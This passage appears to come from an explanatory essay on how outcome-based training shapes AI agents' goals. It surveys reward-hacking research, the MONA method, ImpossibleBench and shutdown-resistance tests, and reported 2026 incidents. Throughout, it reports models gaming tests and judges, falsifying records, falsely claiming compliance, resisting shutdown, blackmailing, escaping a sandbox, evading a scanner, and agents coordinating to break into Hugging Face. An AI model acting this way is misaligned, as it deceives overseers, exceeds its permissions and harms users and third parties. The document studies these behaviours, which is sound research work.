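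Shah answered that a well-motivated AI should realise that it needs to help us understand our values, and should avoid irreversible actions with large effects until we do. Dai replied that we can't say which effects are large or irreversible without already knowing what matters. This is a serious difficulty, because even when an action is clearly irreversible, such as erasing a disk, whether it matters depends on what was on the disk and who cares. Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest that the other problems were less urgent, but he still thought it useful to discuss them separately.

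He also admitted that the definition is very imprecise. "What H wants" is hard to define, and so is "trying" when applied to a trained system. He wrote that it would be a mistake to assume a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people use contraception.

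## Training on results and training on steps

Developers can't write a decision rule directly into a large neural network. They shape the network's behaviour with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system attempts many tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If only success earns a reward, we might expect the agent to push hard for success. Perhaps developers could train an agent to try well by rewarding how it goes about a task.

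A *reward on results* depends only on how the task ends, such as whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. A *reward on steps* depends on whether each step was good when the model took it. Here are three ways a model might simplify 16/64, each scored under both rewards.

| Solution | Reward on results | Reward on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom by 8 to get 2/8, then by 2 to get 1/4 | 1 | 1, then 1 |
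| Cross out both 6s to get 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Divide top and bottom by 8 to get 2/8, then by 2 to get 1/3 | 0 | 1, then 0 |

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 is an invalid method that happens to give the right answer, 1/4. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how unsound reasoning can produce a right answer. A reward on results gives this reasoning full marks. It gives nothing to a model that reasons soundly until a slip at the end, and it doesn't show where the slip was. A reward on steps solves both problems, but it requires a judge who can recognise a good step, whereas a single line of code can check whether the answer is 1/4.

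### The early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of reward on grade-school problems. Models trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, against 22.3% for models that learned to imitate solutions written by people. The gap was larger in reasoning, where the best model trained only on final answers made mistakes in 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on steps. Raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the reasoning-error figures are rough.

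Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and had people label 800,000 solution steps. They trained a judge on these labels and used it to choose among many solutions to each problem. Its choice was right for 78.2% of the problems. On a separate set of recent science and maths exams, the judge trained on steps scored 72.9%, and one trained on results scored 63.8%. But the researchers didn't train a model to get high scores from either judge, so they couldn't find out whether it would learn to get them with wrong solutions.

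Developers have since relied heavily on rewarding results. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, says this is because such rewards are cheap and reliable, citing the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as an example. Theory also now gives less reason to think that learning from results must be much harder than learning from steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, it is no harder statistically, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the task. So the case for rewarding steps now depends more on how a system reaches its answers than on how many it gets right.

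### Right answers by bad routes

Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but a guess has probability p of being right. If training rewards only results, guessing has an expected reward of p and admitting defeat has a reward of 0, so guessing is better however small p is. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models search for an answer that fits instead of deriving one, but leaves it to others to run the training experiment that would test this.

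*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found a similar shortcut in puzzles where a model has to discover a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed each train's direction. A checker that looks only at the given trains accepts both kinds of answer, so the researchers also tested each answer on a logically equivalent puzzle, where only a real rule would still work. The shortcut appeared in GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had learned from automatically checked results, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which hadn't. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

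Mang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they changed the reward. They first trained a small model on final answers and examined its correct solutions. In some, the model made no progress and then abruptly wrote down the right answer, a jump they call a *Miracle Step*. They suspected the model had memorised some answers before this training began. When they made it answer without working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

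They then rewarded whole solutions using a marking scheme written for each problem, which reduced Miracle Steps by 71%. They gave the model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, an American maths competition. The share of problems for which it found at least one right answer with sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. So rewarding the working can improve it a great deal, at least when somebody has written a good marking scheme.

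Shortcuts can come from flawed training data as well as from rewards on results. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models on stories about what one character thinks another believes. Models trained on flawed data learned shortcuts whether they were trained by reinforcement or by imitating examples, so the paper attributes the shortcuts to the data. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learned to pick tools based on superficial cues in the prompt. This largely stopped when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. An extra reward for using a tool only when the task needed it also removed the shortcut, without making the agents worse at the task.

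*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) presents a theorem that fits both explanations. If an easy shortcut predicts the reward perfectly in the training data, and the intended reasoning is much harder to learn, then training on results can produce a system that relies on the shortcut, though the theorem doesn't imply that it must. Similarly, the backup agent's thousand nights of training without a faulty disk didn't determine which goal it learned.

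### Fooling a judge of steps

People are too slow and expensive to judge every step in a large training run, so developers often use another model as the judge. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when a small language model learns only from such a judge. They trained it on AIME problems with two judges.

With a judge called Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the model never got more than about 4% of the answers right. To see what it had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems while leaving the mathematics unchanged. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had scored 0.246 before training, so style accounted for

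(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 43%

of the improvement.

The other judge, Qwen, looks for errors and gives a solution the score of its worst step. The model soon learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and nothing else. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so it earned a perfect score even though the designers wanted careful reasoning, and accuracy fell to zero.

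The experiment shows that a judge can give high marks to something that only looks like effort. It doesn't show how much damage the same judges would do to a more capable model, because these problems were far too hard for this one before training.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) deliberately introduced scoring errors into a narrow task where a program could score both the decision and the reasons for it exactly. The damage grew 2.3 times as steeply when the errors made the scoring too lenient as when they made it too strict. If this holds more widely, a developer should prefer a judge that rejects some good steps to one that accepts some bad ones.

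But even an excellent judge sees only the steps the model writes down. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies *implicit reward hacking*, where a model uses a shortcut but writes plausible reasoning that hides it. A judge could approve every written step even though the model got its answer another way.

One response is to reward both steps and results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several such methods. One of them, Posterior-GRPO, is for writing code and makes the reward for reasoning depend on what happens when the code runs. An empty promise to solve the problem would then earn nothing. But a sensible attempt that fails through bad luck may earn nothing either, so the agent is again under pressure to get the result.

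### Approval without hindsight

Even if the judge is good at assessing each step separately, an agent rewarded on its steps can still learn to use an early step to make a later one easier to pass off as good. This is possible because ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so an early step gets credit for rewards that come later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* to prevent this. If r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ for the next and so on, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise

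r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

(sometimes with a discount for later rewards). MONA trains it to maximise

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the present step will be later on. The optimisation is myopic because a step gets no credit for later rewards. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead. The agent can still learn a long plan, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step.

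Suppose we train the backup agent with a reward of 1 for a complete copy at midnight. If there is a 5% chance of a halt, disabling the stop command at ten o'clock raises the agent's chance of success from 0.949 to 0.999, so ordinary training reinforces this action. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approves of it at ten, before anyone knows whether there will be a copy. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that under MONA, an agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the present step, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

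### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. They built three environments where this was possible and gave both methods the same supervision in each comparison.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got a reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate tests that it hadn't written. (The researchers had prompted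 the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.)

In the loan environment, a model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received 1 for choosing the rewarded decision and −1 for choosing the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

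The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and then to base its decision on their descriptions' tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

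The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for each of the two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates for the neural-network version from the original team's released data.

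| | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues give training curves instead of rates for the two language-model environments, but the pattern is the same. MONA even worked on a grid agent that always cheated at the start of training, which suggests that it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

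### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a brilliant plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder, and people understood how good it was only after the game, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. Because of this drawback, and because they think developers can usually detect and fix cheating in present systems, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for those systems. They intend it for systems whose strategies people can no longer understand.

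The quality of the approval matters too. The overseer in the grid experiment was ideal, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with an overseer that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have needed more training.

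Letting the overseer see how things turn out can bring the cheating back. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate model that was no longer being trained, and based the approval on whether that model's decision was right. The agent learned to hint at nationality in ways that influenced the model. The overseer therefore has to approve what looks sensible beforehand, even though hindsight would often make the approval more accurate.

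MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. For example, an agent that can see the tests can write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Developers can divide the work into smaller steps, but an overseer still has to notice any problem in each one.

### What the agent ends up wanting

Suppose the backup agent has learned from approval of each step and now does exactly what its overseer would like. It might want to make a good attempt, or it might want approval. It might want the copy itself and have learned that approved steps usually produce one. Or it might have no goal of this kind, just a habit of running certain commands. As long as the overseer is watching and the disk works, the agent can earn the same reward in all four cases.

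Uesato and colleagues trained a judge to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions agreed more closely with people's assessments of the steps than with the final-answer labels. They warn that this may be peculiar to their dataset. But if labels about results can teach a judge to assess steps, we can't assume that rewards for steps will teach an agent to care about steps.

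Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although MONA removes an incentive to cheat over several steps, an agent may still do so for reasons that don't come from this training, such as a "character" that developers instilled in some other way. The loan experiment shows that the MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, but it doesn't show what goal, if any, the agent had.

To learn more, an administrator could guarantee either the copy or approval and see which makes the agent stop working. She could also give it a task that no honest attempt can complete, as the coding benchmark ImpossibleBench does, and see whether it cheats or reports failure.

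## Tests of language models on tasks that cannot be done as specified

It is easier to tell which kind of goal the backup agent has on a night when its only disk is broken. Researchers have given language models similar tasks, in which an honest attempt fails and only breaking the instructions produces the result.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Programmers often check code with automated tests, which run the code and compare its output with an expected value. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered such tests so that they contradicted the written specification of what the code should do. For example, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the answer that 7 isn't prime. A correct function fails that test, so any program that passes every test violates the specification. The researchers told the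 models to put the specification first, and counted every pass as cheating.

The researchers altered the tests in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces one expected value with a wrong one. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different answer to the same question. They made both kinds of change to 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in large software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. For SWE-bench, they discarded any change that let the known correct fix pass the altered tests.

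GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 50% of the time. Some models mostly changed the tests, though they had been told not to. Others often left the tests alone and wrote code that passed them without meeting the specification.

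More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a large project even to find a shortcut through it. If so, the cheating rate partly measures ability, since a weak model may have a low rate because it can't find a way to cheat.

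Reviewing transcripts doesn't reliably catch cheating. Two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. Some of the cheating they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tested model had invented the excuse or had misunderstood the task.

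### Which outcome the cheating serves

GPT-5's cheating makes sense for an agent whose goal is the outcome that the tests pass. An agent whose goal is the outcome that the program does what the specification asks has no reason to cheat, because a program that passes by violating the specification doesn't achieve that outcome. In the backup example, the cheating agent is like one that wants the checking script to find a copy, whether or not the copy is any good.

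Training that rewards passing tests could produce such a goal, but ImpossibleBench measures only what finished models do. A model might also treat the tests as a better guide to what the user wants than the specification. This is reasonable in many software projects, where the documentation is out of date and the tests aren't. It is harder to defend here, because the researchers told the models which to follow.

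### What the prompts change

Zhong and colleagues compared several prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, always telling the model not to modify the tests. In the loosest prompt, they asked it to follow the specification "and pass all tests". In the strictest, they told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not contrive code to pass. Changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt.

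The strict prompt changed two things at once. It let a model finish by reporting a flawed test, and it ruled out code written just to pass. Replacing an outcome goal with an attempt goal is therefore only one possible explanation for the drop in cheating. A model that still had the goal of making the tests pass, but obeyed explicit prohibitions, would also have cheated less.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could vary the two parts of the order independently:

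| | Only passing counts as finishing | Reporting a flawed test also counts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule against contrived code | "Pass all tests." | "Pass all tests, or report any that are flawed." |
| Rule against contrived code | "Pass all tests, but don't contrive code to pass them." | "Pass all tests or report any that are flawed, but don't contrive code to pass them." |

The loosest and strictest prompts correspond roughly to the top left and bottom right of this table. This match is inferred from the prompts' wording, and Zhong and colleagues did not use this design. What counts as finishing would matter most if cheating decreased mainly from the left column to the right, and the prohibition would matter most if it decreased mainly from the top row to the bottom.

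Another prompt was the same as the loosest one except that it dropped the words "and pass all tests". GPT-5 and o3 each still cheated more than 85% of the time. Leaving the outcome out of the instruction therefore did little to reduce cheating, perhaps because the models could see the tests, were told about each failure, and inferred that they were supposed to pass.

Even the full experiment in the table would test only how a model responds to orders. A model whose final goal was to follow instructions could behave differently in all four cells without that goal changing.

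### A way to stop

On SWE-bench, GPT-5 reached its rates of 76% and 54% even with a strict prompt that told it to stop. With a looser prompt, its rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 54% to 66%, and that of Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 50% to 55%. The choice of prompt made a much larger difference on LiveCodeBench.

One possible reason is that the models had been told to stop but had no way to end the run. The main experiments required a fixed number of turns, and a model that submitted honest code was told it had failed and had to continue. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried letting models flag a task for a human, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

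Most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models, then, depended on having no honest way to finish. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed determination to make the tests pass, since the models could have kept cheating when given an honest option and mostly did not. But they were also told to use that option when the task contained errors, so obedience could explain the result too.

Allowing repeated submissions had the opposite effect. Averaged over the models, it raised the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, which gives developers some reason to allow it. If a fraction f of all tasks is impossible, retrying adds about 3(1 − f) passes on ordinary tasks and 5f cheats per 100 tasks. With f = 0.1, that is 2.7 extra passes and 0.5 extra cheats. Whether the extra passes justify the extra cheats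 depends on how much harm a cheat does. Some of the ordinary passes may also be cheats.

A developer can also restrict access to the tests, which doesn't require knowing a model's goal. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved ordinary performance. Read-only access worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing the tests. It didn't stop models from writing code contrived to pass them.

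### Newer models

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. Anthropic has since tested newer ones on its own impossible coding problems, both with and without a prompt that discourages cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, and the technology site All Things How, which covers Claude Opus 4.7, give these cheating rates:

| Model | No special prompt | Prompt against cheating |
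|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 cheated as often as its predecessor by default but responded far better to being told not to. (Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a set of only 40 problems, so small differences may be chance.)

Prompting a model not to cheat doesn't always reduce cheating. In another test, Anthropic gave models impossible tasks to do through a computer's graphical interface. The prompt against cheating cut Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time without the prompt and 31.6% of the time with it.

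Anthropic also describes breaches outside such tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that it represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic found such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored and says they were aimed at the user's task rather than any independent goal.

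That rate is compatible with much higher rates in tests, because most everyday tasks are possible. If one task in 1,000 were impossible and a model cheated on 10% of those, it would cheat on 0.01% of all tasks.

### Shutdown before the task is finished

A task can also become impossible because somebody intends to switch the agent off before it finishes. An outcome goal can then give the agent an incentive to resist being switched off, and Palisade Research tested whether language models act on this incentive. In its experiment, a model solves a series of maths problems and runs a command to request each new one. Partway through, it receives a message that the next request will shut down the machine. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

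*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the results for thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was instructed to put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction".

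Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. An agent that only has to attempt all the problems has the same reason to resist as an agent that wants them answered, since it can't attempt problems it never receives. We therefore can't infer from resistance in this experiment which kind of goal a model has.

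This might not even be evidence that the model was disobeying. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) argue that the models had conflicting orders and that it was unclear which took priority. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
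| The shutdown message comes during the task | 7% |
| The user has also said in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user has said that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown message comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a model as non-compliant unless it immediately requested the next problem. A model that first tried to save its answers therefore failed. They also tested o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, on the last three versions, and both complied every time.

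The last version is the most informative because it kept the original instructions and changed only the timing of the shutdown. An agent that wanted to survive would still have resisted, but none of the models did. As in Ward and colleagues' test of intention, the behaviour stopped once the outcome was secure. This suggests that most of the resistance in this environment came from unfinished work rather than a wish to keep running.

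The versions with a clearer order of priority have the same weakness as the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the models had probably seen that staying on would help with the task, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. On that view, clearer wording overrides the incentive to stay on without removing it. The commenter added that no prompt can list every action that is harmful but useful for the task.

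Another participant replied that a model that adopts whatever goal it is given is much less worrying than one with a goal of its own, because a user can add a rule that outranks the task. The reader answered that an agent that works out for each new task that it should avoid shutdown may be about as dangerous as one that always wants to survive. They disagreed mainly about whether users will be able to rely on such rules. The experiments support the view that users can when the rule is simple and the task is short, but do not settle harder cases.

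The models may also have thought they were playing a game. In the runs where Gemini didn't comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge 33% of the time if it had no advance warning, and 89% of the time if it had been told to allow a shutdown. One participant in the discussion compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

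BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a small independent check on the dispute over wording. In 100 runs of Palisade's environment with instructions to allow a shutdown, o4-mini resisted about 15% of the time, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own runs. It never resisted in another 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, while zero in 1,000 runs would lower the limit to about 0.3%. Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions didn't eliminate resistance, and DeepMind's researchers found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own.

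Thorstad doubts that these results tell us much about whether we could switch off an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe, because nobody stood to be harmed in the experiment, it used a single kind of task, and clear instructions largely solved the problem. He also says that the resistance came mainly from Grok 4. That is fair for the three models whose rates he gives, but o4-mini resisted shutdown in nearly a quarter of Palisade's runs despite being told to comply.

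Another experiment is harder to explain by unclear instructions. Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to reveal the affair. A reader of the DeepMind post pointed out that, in Anthropic's follow-up, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement shared their goals. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and suspicion of the set-up.

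### Targets that conflict with rules

Companies often give people a target and a set of rules without checking whether anyone can meet the target within the rules. An agent in this position can get the result the user asked for by breaking a rule, which makes the conflict more realistic than in a test that contradicts its own specification.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios of this kind. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database contains only 30. The honest course is to invite those 30 and miss the target. One model instead treated the ineligible patients' results as errors and falsified their records.

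Each scenario has a version that demands the outcome, with wording such as "We must ensure", and another that only describes the benefits of reaching it. In a revision of the paper with newer models, Li and colleagues report how often each model deliberately broke the rules:

| Model | Outcome demanded | Outcome only encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
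| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |

The paired results imply that the twelve models together broke the rules in about 34% of runs when the prompt required the outcome and 29% when it didn't, so the requirement made little difference on average. The setting could matter far more. In two scenarios with almost the same statistical work, models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

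Ignorance of the rules explains few of these breaches. When Li and colleagues later asked GPT-5.5 to assess its own runs, it judged 14 of its 17 breaches unethical. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 21.2% of runs, up from 6.3% for GPT-5.1, while Gemini's rate fell from 55.6% to 43.8% between versions. These figures come from invented scenarios that other language models scored, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often breaches happen in real work.

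Claude Opus 4.7 had no breaches in 80 runs here, yet it cheated on 45% of Anthropic's impossible coding problems by default. Perhaps it treats falsifying medical data as far more serious than contriving code to pass a test, or the explicit rules in the business scenarios deterred it. Either way, one kind of test is not enough to justify giving it a single label such as "outcome agent".

Whether the agent has to reach a particular level of performance also matters. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulated a market where AI agents run coffee businesses, found no misconduct when the agents were only maximising net income. An agent asked to earn as much as possible can always keep pursuing that goal honestly, which is not true of an agent required to earn more than the market allows.

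### Orders to keep going

The tests so far do not show how much of the misconduct comes from pressure to finish. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines this by keeping the rule fixed and varying how strongly the agent is pushed to complete the task. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven fictional organisations, with staff directories, internal documents and chat. In each scenario, the agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift. The people who could approve an exception are away, so the only honest option is to leave the task unfinished and report back.

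Some runs gave the agent only the task. In others, the researchers also told it to finish the task, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The user stated the rule in some versions, and in others the agent had to find it in an internal document. The table gives the average rates at which 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, broke the rule.

| Where the rule appears | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
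|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Pressure to finish increased breaches even though it did not change what was permitted. This is better evidence about the success condition than the prompts in ImpossibleBench. But moving the rule from a document to the user's instruction had a much larger effect, cutting breaches under pressure from 43.6% to 8.5%. An administrator who wants her backup agent to leave a colleague's disk alone should therefore say so in the instruction itself, and also avoid demanding success at any cost.

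In one scenario, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. When the rule was in a document, Google's Gemma 4 12B stopped and reported the missing signature, but it released the payment after the software had sent it back to work twice. When the user had stated the same rule, the model kept refusing to release the payment through all six reminders.

Among the tasks where a model broke the rule only under pressure, half of the breaches came before any reminder, when the agent had received only the initial instructions to finish. Lee and colleagues also tried sending an automated notice, with no instruction to continue, whenever the agent stopped. Breaches then rose significantly above the rate without pressure in at most one of the 24 combinations of model and rule position. The instruction to continue seems to matter, rather than the interruption.

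The agents usually had not overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the breaches under pressure where a document contained the rule, the agent had opened the relevant passage before it first used a work tool. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification. The models differed greatly, though. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke these rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. All were open models running in the same software, so the averages may not apply to other systems.

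Lee and colleagues had another model examine 178 runs in which an agent broke the rule only under pressure. In 60 of them, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied. In another 49, it described what it had done without mentioning that this broke the rule. An administrator who read only those reports would have thought the agent had finished the job honestly.

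## Incidents and developers' instructions in 2026

The agents in these tests falsified the records of imaginary patients and released imaginary grants, but in 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke rules on systems that real people were using. These incidents are evidence about what capable agents do when they have hours or days to get past an obstacle, though they lack the controls of an experiment.

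### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited use of it inside the company, then paused access because it was doing things that earlier tests had missed.

In one case, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark where the aim is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it tried to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, as the benchmark's instructions required. Its *sandbox*, a closed environment that restricts what a model can reach, blocked the submission, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness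 in the sandbox and then published its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries.

In this case the model could have completed the authorised task by posting to Slack, but it pursued a second outcome that its user had ruled out. It may have been unsure which instructions took priority, as Google DeepMind's researchers argued was the case in the shutdown experiments. That uncertainty would explain why it tried GitHub, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier, unless it took the barrier for a technical fault.

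Earlier models gave up on the public submission when they met the same barrier, and OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence. But the earlier models may have had the same goal of publishing and been unable to find a weakness, so we can't conclude that their goal was only to try.

In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and it tried to obtain them. When an automatic scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user that it was bypassing the scanner.

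OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them better kept it within its limits for longer. If an agent breaks a limit because it forgot it, the remedy is better memory rather than a different goal. But forgetting doesn't explain the second case well, because the model described the scanner while evading it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows each run as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a series of innocent-looking steps towards something nobody would approve. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier runs with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged the remaining cases to be minor, although in one of them the model tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason.

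### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that post on 20 July, the same day it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack happened between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw, and its goal is to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

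OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. They were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

Many of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to succeed, and some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was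 therefore

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. (Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible but very hard.) This is the clearest sign in either investigation that the trouble began where honest attempts failed.

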